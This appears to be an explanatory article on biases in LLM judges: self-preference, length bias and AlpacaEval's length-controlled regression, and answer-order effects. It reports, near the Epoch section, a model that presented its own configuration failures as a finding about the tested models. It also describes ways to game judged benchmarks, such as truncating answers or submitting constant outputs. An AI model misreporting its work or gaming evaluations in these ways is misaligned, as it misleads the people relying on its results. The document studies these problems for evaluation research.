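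| | Weaker model | Weaker relative | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Both right | 55% | 55% | 77% |
| Only the model right | 5% | 5% | 13% |
| Both wrong | 15% | 15% | 7% |
| Same wrong answer | 9% | 13.5% | 4.2% |
| Judged score | 64% | 68.5% | 81.2% |

The judge gives the model related to it 4.5 points more than an equally good model, and the stronger model's lead over the weaker one falls from 30 points to about 17. If the weaker model had matched the judge's errors only by chance, its judged score would have been exactly right.

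Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they had each company's most accurate model grade the other models. Each judge overscored models less accurate than itself, often most of all those from its own company, and underscored more accurate ones. Overscoring less accurate models is the familiar compression of scores from a grader with imperfect specificity. The extra credit for models from the judge's own company is more dangerous for a ranking, because other models of the same quality don't get it.

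Using a judge from a company that has no model in the ranking reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because models from different companies also make many of the same errors. In the HELM data, after allowing for how accurate the models were, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only 2.2 percentage points more than two from different companies. In the Hugging Face data, a shared company added 6.6 points and a shared architecture (the underlying model design) added 7.6. Most of the agreement was present even without a known shared company or architecture. Kim and colleagues recommend using correct answers to measure each judge's error rates on each model.

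### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, or those of related models, more than their quality warrants. It is hard to measure because the judge's answers may be better. If a judge votes for its own answer in 75% of comparisons and that answer is better in 70% of them, only the remaining 5 percentage points need another explanation.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, divide such an excess into two parts. One is unearned credit, where the judge votes for its own answer although the other is better. The other is unrecognised merit, where it votes against its own answer although that one is better:

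net bias = unearned credit − unrecognised merit

The judge in the example might vote for itself in 90% of the comparisons it deserves to win and 40% of those it deserves to lose. The undeserved wins would then add 12 percentage points to its win rate and the missed wins would subtract 7, giving the net bias of 5 points. Large errors of both kinds could also cancel out, leaving a net bias of zero.

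To separate a judge's preference from the quality of the answers, a study needs an outside measure of which answer is better. An answer key or a test program can provide one for maths, code and multiple-choice questions. For open-ended answers, researchers have mostly used other LLMs, which may share the judge's mistakes.

#### Comparing answers of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of equally good answers. They had 20 models answer 100 AlpacaEval prompts, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers to the same prompt counted as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones from the others. The models judged each pair twice, with the order swapped,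 and a choice counted only if it was the same both times.

From the share of pairs in which a judge firmly chose its own answer, Yang and colleagues subtracted a baseline from pairs in which neither answer was its own. There they named one of the two answers in advance and counted how often the judge firmly chose that one. The results went in both directions:

| Judge | Firmly chose its own answer | Baseline | Difference in points |
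|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Of the 20 judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine marked them down, and three showed no clear tendency. When Yang and colleagues gave the judges pairs in which one answer was clearly better, seven chose it less than 80% of the time, and four of those were close to guessing. The other 13 were more capable but not reliably fairer, as six favoured their own answers, five marked them down, and two showed almost no tendency either way.

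The differences are large, but they do not isolate a judge's preference for its own answers. Yang and colleagues argue that subtracting the baseline removes any general taste, such as a taste for long answers. But they define the baseline over all ordered pairs of other models' answers, so each pair counts twice, once with each answer as the named one. The baseline therefore equals half the share of pairs in which the judge made a firm choice, and subtracting it corrects for indecision but not for taste. A judge that likes long answers and also writes them would show a positive difference even if it could not tell which answer was its own.

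The test of equal quality is also rough. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points per answer, twice the margin that defined a tie, and the rank correlation between their scores was 0.66. Three human experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality. Their groupings agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs, though Yang and colleagues had deliberately chosen difficult pairs. If GPT-5 and Gemini overrate Claude's answers, some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's votes against those answers may have been correct.

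*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports a more uniform result for judges that handle images as well as text. Every judge tested favoured itself, though GPT-4o did so only slightly. When four models built on Alibaba's Qwen judged one another, the judge also favoured the other model in nine of the 12 pairings. Since self-preference runs in both directions among text judges but only one among image judges, it would be unwise to subtract a standard amount of it from a judge's verdicts.

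#### How much of it is about the self?

A judge that could not solve a problem might vote for its own wrong answer because it cannot tell right solutions from wrong ones, whoever wrote them, rather than because it favours its own work. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier experiments with a control. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured how strongly the judge preferred its own. Then they replaced that answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured again. Only the difference between the two measurements can come from the answer being the judge's own.

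| Judge | Task | Vote for its own inferior answer | Excess over others' inferior answers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | +22.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Competition maths | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |

Across 37,448 comparisons, 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after the control. In about half of the experiments, the remainder was not statistically significant. GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own inferior news summaries than for inferior ones by other models. Asking judges to reason before voting, which earlier work had recommended as a remedy, lowered self-preference in some cases and raised it in others.

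Some results differ substantially from the average, as the MMLU rows show, and larger models still tended to show more self-preference than smaller ones. Those rows are based on small samples of 58 inferior answers for Llama-3.3-70B and 50 for Qwen2.5-72B. Most of the 20 judges that Yang and colleagues tested were already old when the study appeared, and none is among today's leading models.

As a judge on MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B voted for the inferior answer an average of 62% of the time when that answer was its own, and about 43% in the control, when it was another model's. The 43% reflects ordinary poor specificity, which lowers every model's J and narrows the gaps between models but treats them alike. The extra 19 percentage points matter most for a ranking because they benefit only Qwen2.5-72B. If it and another model each deserved to lose 20% of their comparisons, and the judge was equally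 good at recognising their better answers, Qwen2.5-72B would finish almost 4 percentage points ahead.

The control may also remove a bias that an evaluator would want to measure. Models often give the same wrong answer, so the substitute in Roytburg and colleagues' test will sometimes repeat the judge's own mistake. If the judge accepts both answers, the test records no self-preference, but the judge is still rewarding its own model and any model that makes the same mistakes, at the expense of models with different weaknesses. When Roytburg and colleagues restricted the substitutes to answers with the same mistake as the judge's, the results were consistent with their main ones, though noisier. The small self-preference that remains after the control is therefore good evidence against the idea that judges favor answers because they wrote them, but weaker evidence that a judge can fairly rank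 a group of models that includes itself.

#### When a judge is right to prefer itself

On tasks with an answer key, strong models prefer their own answers partly because those answers are better, so a raw count of a model's votes for itself is a poor measure of bias. Roytburg and colleagues note that several studies have found judges to be more accurate on tasks they can do well themselves. A capable judge should often vote for itself, and an evaluator who adjusted its votes to an even split would penalise the better model.

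The reply is weaker for open-ended answers. Showing that a judge was right to prefer its own answer requires independent evidence that the answer was better. In the open-ended experiments that Roytburg and colleagues repeated, a majority of three other LLMs decided which answer was better, except for the news summaries, where GPT-5 decided. If all of these models favor the same kind of prose, they will confirm one another's preferences. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that labels from LLMs may carry other biases, and they call for human labels.

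Changing a judge's instructions can reduce its preference for its own model's answers, though this doesn't settle what causes the preference. Yang and colleagues had four judges with high self-preference choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority of the five choices as the verdict. Self-preference fell by 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat but by 31.5% on average, so much of it remained. The judges were still about as good at spotting a clearly better answer.

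### A tie on benchmarks, 17 points apart by hand

Two models with similar benchmark results can score very differently when people grade their work. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes an index that combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one number, with more weight given to harder benchmarks. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly level at the top of the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch's staff gave six models tasks from their own work and graded the results by hand. Astra averaged 65%, and Fable averaged 17 points more. Neither model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task.

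The percentages are shares of rubric items. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch*, their account of an earlier round in October, that a score of 65% means the work satisfied 65% of the points on which Epoch would assess a human, and that 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over. In that round, the predecessors of these two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both scored 65%.

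The two measures differ in much more than who did the marking, so the 17 points can't be read as the error in automatic grading alone. The benchmarks in the index consist mostly of well-defined problems, while Epoch's tasks include designing graphics and planning research. In October Hong and colleagues found the models better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement. GPT-6 Astra, for example, set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs in a pilot experiment returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models under test. A model has little opportunity to make that kind of mistake on a problem with a checkable answer.

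A single index number can also hide differences that automatic grading detects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. Two models that tie on the index may therefore be far apart on a particular selection of work, even without grading errors.

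Epoch's test is small, too. The October round had 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, so changing the score on one task from 0% to 100% moves the average by nine points. The rubric items also vary in difficulty, so a 17-point lead does not correspond to a fixed amount of extra useful work.

Different tasks may therefore explain part of the gap, and perhaps most of it. Epoch would have to mark the same answers both by hand and automatically to find out how much the graders contributed. Hong reports that the models preferred their own output to better work by humans. This is one hint that automatic marking would have made errors on this material, since a model acting as judge could have missed the shortcomings that Epoch's staff marked down.

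## Length bias in automatic judges and how AlpacaEval corrects for it

Length bias is a grader's tendency to prefer longer answers beyond what their quality warrants. Because some models usually write longer answers than others, this bias can put models in the wrong order even when the judge doesn't favor any company's models. The best-documented case is AlpacaEval, whose designers measured the bias on their own leaderboard and built a statistical correction.

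### How AlpacaEval scored models

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early chatbot from Stanford University. In the version that Dubois and colleagues studied in early 2024, the tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, each answered all 805. A judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, received each pair of answers in random order and gave a probability that the tested model's answer was better. The win rate was the average of these probabilities, so the baseline scored 50% against itself.

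The designers had not corrected for length at first because people showed a similar preference for longer answers in the data they analysed. That was reasonable for a tool they used in their own development work, but a public leaderboard gave developers a reason to exploit any bias in the judge.

To find out how much they could gain, Dubois and colleagues ran the same models with one extra sentence in the prompt. It asked either for as much detail as possible or for a concise answer that still gave all the necessary information. These are the raw win rates, for models that newer ones have long since replaced:

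| Model | Asked to be concise | No extra sentence | Asked for detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

GPT-4 Turbo beat its own standard answers 64% to 36% when one sentence added to the prompt asked it for more detail. When asked to be concise, it scored lower than Claude 2.1 did when asked for detail, although GPT-4 Turbo won three times as often as Claude when neither was given such an instruction. Asking Alpaca 7B for more detail barely raised its score, because length did not make up for bad answers.

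This swing measures how strongly the score depends on verbosity, but some of that dependence may reflect better answers rather than length bias. Someone who asks how to plan a trip may well be better off with the detailed answer, and a model that tries to be brief can leave out something useful.

### Where the preference comes from

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that length helps an answer mainly because longer answers usually contain more information. They had GPT-4 Turbo compare ordinary answers with altered ones. An answer pasted three times in a row won less than half of its comparisons with the original, and so did answers full of broad, unrelated details. Answers that covered the relevant points more thoroughly won more than half. A prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4's own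 win rate from 50% to 70%.

A judge can also prefer a longer answer when the extra text only looks informative. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of answers with equivalent factual content, then added authoritative-sounding but empty clauses to one answer in each pair. GPT-4o-mini preferred the answer with the added clauses every time, but it penalised obvious filler.

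The preference may come from how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the answer they prefer from each pair, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three sets of such choices, one from human markers, one from upvotes on technical forums and one produced automatically. In each set, the preferred answer was slightly more likely to be the longer one. The tendency was much stronger in the reward models trained on these sets, with correlations between length and score of 0.55 to 0.72. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) also reports a strong correlation, for a reward model trained on a different set of human choices about helpfulness and harmlessness.

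If the judge models were trained similarly, they could have picked up the same preference. This is plausible but hard to confirm, because companies do not publish the training data of most leading judges.

The same process encourages models to write more. In the question-answering experiment by Singhal and colleagues, RLHF lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 98% of the gain in reward came from the shift to longer answers. Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a rule that only rewarded answers for being close to a longer target length. They had LLM judges compare the trained models with the model they started from:

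| Task | Win rate after ordinary RLHF | Win rate after training for length alone |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 58% | 59% |
| Conversation | 63% | 64% |

So when an LLM judge scores the answers, a developer can get nearly all the benefit of RLHF without knowing which answers people prefer. Length alone doesn't explain the improvement, though. On question answering, picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave longer text than the length-trained model wrote, but won only 48% of comparisons. Training for length apparently also made the answers more descriptive.

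A later comparison by Hu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They tested Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after training on preferences. The training raised the models' win rates, but by more on ordinary AlpacaEval than on their own version, in which the baseline's answers were about as long as the tested model's.

### The regression, term by term

Dubois and colleagues set out to estimate what the judge would have preferred if the two answers had been the same length. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with three terms inside the logistic function σ:

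P(judge prefers the model's answer) = σ(model term + length term + instruction term)

The model term is θ_m − θ_b, where m is the tested model and b is the baseline. It works like the difference in strengths in a Bradley-Terry model and is the same for all 805 instructions.

The length term is

φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation of the length differences)

The length difference is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's. Dividing it by its standard deviation makes length differences comparable across models. The function tanh then squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. Differences of one, two and three standard deviations become 0.76, 0.96 and 0.995, so extra length has a large effect at first and almost none once the difference is already large. Each model has its own coefficient φ, which measures how strongly length affected the verdicts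 on that model and can be negative if longer answers did worse.

The instruction term is (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x, where γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline and the ψ values let the effect of that difficulty vary by model. For example, GPT-4 Turbo might be much stronger on coding requests than on others. Including this term lets the regression explain more of the variation in the verdicts, which makes the estimate of the length effect more precise.

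Dubois and colleagues estimated the difficulties first, from all the models together, and then fitted the other coefficients for each model separately. Adding a new model to the leaderboard therefore doesn't change the existing scores.

To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and averaged the predictions over the instructions:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of σ(θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x)

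The length-corrected score still behaves like a win rate. The baseline gets 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns 60% into 40%. Dividing a score by answer length would lose both properties.

Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, so its model and instruction terms are zero, and φ is 0.6. If its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.46, and the raw win rate is σ(0.46) = 61%. Setting the length term to zero gives a corrected win rate of σ(0) = 50%.

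| Length of the model's answer compared with the baseline's | Raw win rate | After length control |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation shorter | 39% | 50% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| One standard deviation longer | 61% | 50% |
| Two standard deviations longer | 64% | 50% |

A model slightly worse than the baseline, with a model term of −0.3, should win 43% of its comparisons. If its answers were one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, it would win 54% and appear to be the better model.

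### What the correction changed

Length control made the scores far less sensitive to the verbosity prompts. GPT-4 Turbo's range shrank from 22.9%–64.3% to 41.9%–51.6%, and Mixtral's scores stayed within one point of each other. The correction worked less well for Claude 2.1, which still scored 18.2% with the concise prompt and 30.3% with the detailed one.

Proprietary models tended to write shorter answers, and many of them rose on the leaderboard. The models that fell the most were open models that had gone through RLHF.

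| Model | Average length relative to the baseline | Raw win rate | Length-controlled | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 56% | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
| Mistral Large | 66% | 21.4% | 32.7% | up 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 68% | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| Contextual AI's Mistral model | 123% | 33.2% | 29.7% | down 8 |
| Snorkel's Mistral model | 128% | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |

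Snorkel's model was almost six points ahead of Claude 3 Opus on raw win rate, but more than ten points behind after length control. Dubois and colleagues suggest that developers of open models may have targeted AlpacaEval and so exploited its bias toward long answers, though training on preference data that favoured long answers would produce the same pattern.

The new ranking was also closer to the one from human votes on Chatbot Arena. Over the 38 models that appeared in both, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, which means that a model's positions in the two rankings typically differed by about two places, down from nearly four. However, the improvement was not statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, since a bootstrap test (which repeats the comparison on resampled data) gave a p-value of 0.07.

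Dubois and colleagues compared the regression with two simpler corrections. Length balancing averages the model's win rate on prompts where its answer is longer with its win rate on prompts where its answer is shorter. Length normalisation divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference.

| Method | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation across verbosity prompts | Points gained by cutting answers short |
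|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The last column comes from a deliberate attempt to cheat. A developer could cut most of a model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Because the short answers would lose and the full-length ones would win, the regression would attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length. Doing this to GPT-4's answers produced a raw win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled one of 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues therefore added a penalty that keeps φ small unless the data strongly support a larger value. The penalty lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*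 (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) later reported a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% for a constant answer that had nothing to do with the instructions.

### When the longer answer is better

If a model's longer answers are also its better ones, setting the length term to zero removes real differences in quality along with the bias. Suppose a judge has no preference for length. On half of the prompts, a model includes a necessary step that the baseline leaves out, so its answers are longer and better, and it wins 70% of the time. On the other half, the two models' answers are equally long and equally good, and it wins 50%. Its true win rate is 60%. But because the model wins more often when its answers are longer, the regression assigns the difference to the length term and gives a corrected win rate of 50%, unless the instruction term happens to capture the pattern.

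A judge with a strong length bias, comparing two equally good models, could have produced exactly the same verdicts. Dubois and colleagues only observed how lengths and verdicts varied together, and such data cannot distinguish the two situations.

Xu and colleagues prove a stricter version of this point. Suppose every answer has its own quality and a fixed length, and the judge responds to

apparent quality = quality + c × length

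where c is the strength of the length preference. Adding δ × length to every answer's quality and subtracting δ from c leaves every apparent quality the same, and so leaves the probability of every verdict the same. No number of comparisons can therefore separate the two. In experiments with real judges, Xu and colleagues increased the number of comparisons 26-fold and learned nothing more about c.

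AlpacaEval gives each model one strength for all its answers instead of a separate quality for each, so the proof does not apply to it directly. The regression can estimate φ because the lengths of a model's answers vary while its strength stays fixed. This estimate assumes that, apart from the difficulty of the instruction, a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones. The invented model with the extra step violates that assumption.

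Xu and colleagues tried length corrections on existing datasets and found that whether the assumption is harmless depends on the task. LLMBar consists of pairs of answers, and people have judged which answer in each pair follows the instruction. In some subsets, the worse answer is superficially attractive. In one of these subsets, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer in 40% of pairs, while people preferred it in only 13%. A correction for length and formatting, fitted using the human verdicts, raised the judge's agreement with them from 58% to 86%. In SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, human raters gave longer summaries higher scores. There, a correction that treated length as irrelevant reduced the share of the best summaries identified in the ranking from 52% to 43%.

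An evaluator can avoid the assumption by running an experiment. Xu and colleagues wrote terse and wordy versions of the same content and had the judge compare them, so the judge's preference measured c directly. This works for answers that evaluators write themselves but is harder with answers that models have already given.

A cheaper safeguard is to collect some trusted verdicts and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With ten or more trusted verdicts, this rule never applied the correction in the tests where length was a legitimate sign of quality. But even with 40 verdicts, it applied the correction in only 59% of the cases where length was misleading.

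Comparing AlpacaEval with Chatbot Arena cannot show whether AlpacaEval's correction removes the right amount of length bias. Dubois and colleagues call the Arena a silver standard and acknowledge that internet users may focus on surface features. Arena voters also reward length, which is why the site later introduced style control. If voters prefer long answers and the corrected AlpacaEval ignores length, the two should disagree somewhat. Yet the correction brought them closer together, perhaps because GPT-4 Turbo favored long answers more than the voters did, or because some developers had tuned their models to score well with similar judges.

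*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often favour more detailed answers and sometimes ask for them, so the right correlation between length and preference may not be zero. An evaluator who wants to predict what users will like should keep the part of the length effect that reflects this preference, while one who wants to know which model is more accurate has reason to keep it only where the extra length makes the answer more accurate.

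### Length bias in newer judges

GPT-4 Turbo's taste for length is a poor guide to the judges in use today, some of which prefer the shorter answer. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave seven judges 500 pairs of answers to maths and science questions. Both answers in a pair reached the correct result, but one was clearer and more coherent. The judges compared the original answers, then saw the pairs again with padding on the worse answer or on the better one. The instructions told them to ignore length. This is how often they chose the better answer:

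| Judge | Original pair | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 98% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 97% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 99% | 81% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 98% | 75% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, so it made more mistakes when the worse answer was longer. All five judges from 2026 marked padded answers down. An evaluator who padded only the worse answers, as an earlier benchmark did, would have concluded that length barely affected these judges. But some of their changed verdicts may have been fair, because padding reduces the clarity that had made an answer the better one. Lukassen and colleagues did not have people judge the padded pairs.

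Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found that judges of the same generation can differ in whether they favour longer or shorter answers. Soumik expanded 50 answers to nearly three times their length while trying to keep the quality equal, then calculated each judge's share of verdicts for the longer answer minus its share for the shorter one. The difference was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With only 50 pairs, the two negative figures are compatible with no preference. When Soumik instead cut answers short, all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time, so even those that did not favour expanded answers favoured the longer answer when the extra text was useful.

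More capable judges generally seem less biased by length. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, small, cheap judges such as Llama 3.1 8B strongly favoured answers with extra clauses that were empty by design. Most of the stronger judges found all the best answers without any correction, although some of these were tested on only one or two sets of answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the terse versions, and applying the correction made its results slightly worse. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) added harmless padding to answers and report a verbosity bias of 0.547 for the smallest judge in their study and about 0.13 for the best-performing family.

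Automatic judges still prefer longer text in some tasks, including summarisation. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and four judges compare the results. When the judges made a choice, the longer summary won 74% of the time, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. After the models rewrote their summaries to be close to a tenth of each article's length, the longer summary won 57% of the time.

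This approach makes the answers equal in length before the judge sees them, so it needs no regression to estimate what the verdict would have been. It works better for summaries, where a word limit is natural, than for open questions, where deciding how much to say is part of the task. Some of the original 74% may have been deserved, since a longer summary can include another important fact, but Zarei and colleagues had no human verdicts to check this against.

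Judges of spoken answers also favour longer ones. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) reports a length preference of 17.3% for LLM judges and 12.9% for human judges. If human preference is the standard, only the 4.4-point difference counts as bias.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) provides the main evidence against widespread length bias. It tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found that the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011 for every judge, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, the two that most favoured expanded answers in Soumik's test.

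A difference in methods may explain part of this conflict. Soumik compared answers that were meant to be equally good, whereas MT-Bench includes many pairs in which one answer is clearly better, which makes length less likely to decide the verdict. A correlation near zero also does not prove that a judge is unbiased. If the shorter answers in a dataset are slightly better, a judge's preference for longer answers could cancel out its preference for better ones. Norman and colleagues used a single set of grading instructions, so their result may not hold for other tasks or prompts.

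Length bias distorts a ranking most when models differ in how much they write. In *AudioJudge* (2025), every judge tended to prefer the longer of two spoken answers that people had rated equal. The judges' rankings of models still had a correlation above 0.9 with the reference ranking, because only about a fifth of the pairs were ties and no model benefited much more than the others. But a correlation that high doesn't guarantee that any one model is ranked accurately. AlpacaEval's raw ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena, and length control still moved GPT-4 up 20 places.

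## How rubrics, judge choice and answer order change open-ended benchmark scores

Even after a correction for answer length, a judged score depends on the evaluator's choice of judge model, instructions, answer order and the program that reads the verdict. These choices matter most when models write free text and there is no answer key. The main example here is Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark that researchers have rerun with different judges and instructions.

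### From a prompt to a score

In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), Li, Chiang and colleagues introduced Arena-Hard-Auto as a cheap way to predict a model's place on Chatbot Arena. They had GPT-4 Turbo rate 200,000 prompts from the site on seven qualities, such as specificity and complexity, and drew 500 from the topics that scored well. Most of the 500 are technical problems.

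Every tested model answers all 500, and a judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, at first a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. A comparison goes through these steps:

1. The judging prompt presents the question and the two answers, labelled A and B. It tells the judge to write its own answer first, then to weigh helpfulness, relevance, concision, creativity, errors and missing information. This is a loose rubric, with no separate mark for each criterion.
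2. The judge ends its reply with one of five verdicts: A is much better, A is slightly better, a tie, B is slightly better, or B is much better.
3. A program searches the reply for the verdict label.
4. The judge sees the same pair again with the answers swapped, so 500 prompts produce 1,000 verdicts.
5. A strong preference counts as three wins, a slight one as one win and a tie as half a win.
6. A Bradley-Terry model turns the wins into a strength for each model, which the leaderboard reports as a win rate against the baseline. Resampling the verdicts gives a confidence interval.

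### What the benchmark does well

In 2024, running the benchmark cost about $20 per model and required no human votes, while Chatbot Arena collected more than 10,000 per model. The scores are also repeatable. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge the same GPT-4.1 mini answers three times and got scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. Across 20 models, the rank correlation between the benchmark and Chatbot Arena was 0.93, or 0.99 when Li and colleagues controlled both rankings for length and formatting. The benchmark is therefore a useful substitute for a developer who has dozens of half-trained versions of a model and can't ask the public to vote on them all.

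However, those 20 models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo down to Llama 2 70B, and most of the correlation comes from telling strong models from weak ones. A judge that reversed the order of the top five and placed the other fifteen correctly would still have a correlation of 0.97. Li and colleagues recognise this problem. In their tests, MT-Bench had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, but its confidence intervals overlapped for more than three quarters of model pairs. On Arena-Hard-Auto, the intervals were separate for 87.4% of pairs. This shows that Arena-Hard-Auto is precise, but a judge with a consistent bias would also produce separate intervals.

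Models with close scores can swap ranks even when the answers and the judge stay the same. In a table of older results from Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page, the models in third, fourth and fifth place score 0.716, 0.715 and 0.714. When Yorke placed GPT-4.1 mini among 27 other models, it ranked 11th, 7th and 11th in the three identical runs.

### The order of the two answers

Answer-order bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. Evaluators measure it without human labels by swapping the answers and asking the judge again. The order can't change which answer is better, so if the judge picks the first answer shown both times, one of the two verdicts must be wrong.

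Zarei and colleagues ran it on 1,200 pairs of news summaries that they had made nearly equal in length. They also varied whether the article came before or after the summaries. With ties not allowed, this is how often each judge picked the same slot both times:

| Judge | Article first: first slot | Article first: second slot | Article last: first slot | Article last: second slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
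| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

In seven of the eight settings, the judge favored the summary next to the article. A judge's order bias therefore depends partly on the prompt's layout, so evaluators can't assume that a bias measured under one layout holds under another.

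Order bias is usually summarized as the distance between the first slot's share of wins and one half, which can hide order effects that run in opposite directions. Norman and colleagues found values from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. By that measure, GPT-OSS-120b with the article last would score about 0.005, among the best, although order decided almost a quarter of its verdicts. Its score would be low because the verdicts that favored the first slot and those that favored the second nearly cancel out. A judge can also be biased and highly repeatable. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same verdicts on every run and had an order bias of 0.125.

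A judge's position bias on one task also only weakly predicts its bias on another. Norman and colleagues measured a modest bias of 0.041 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on MT-Bench. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that, on summaries, the same model chose the second slot in both answer orders for 794 pairs and the first slot in both orders for only one.

Averaging the two orders, as Arena-Hard-Auto does, stops either model from gaining by its position. It does not recover the missing information about quality. If the slot decides both verdicts, each answer wins once, and the pair counts as half a win. When this happens on a share f of the pairs, and the model wins a share w of the rest,

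score = (1 − f) × w + f × 50%

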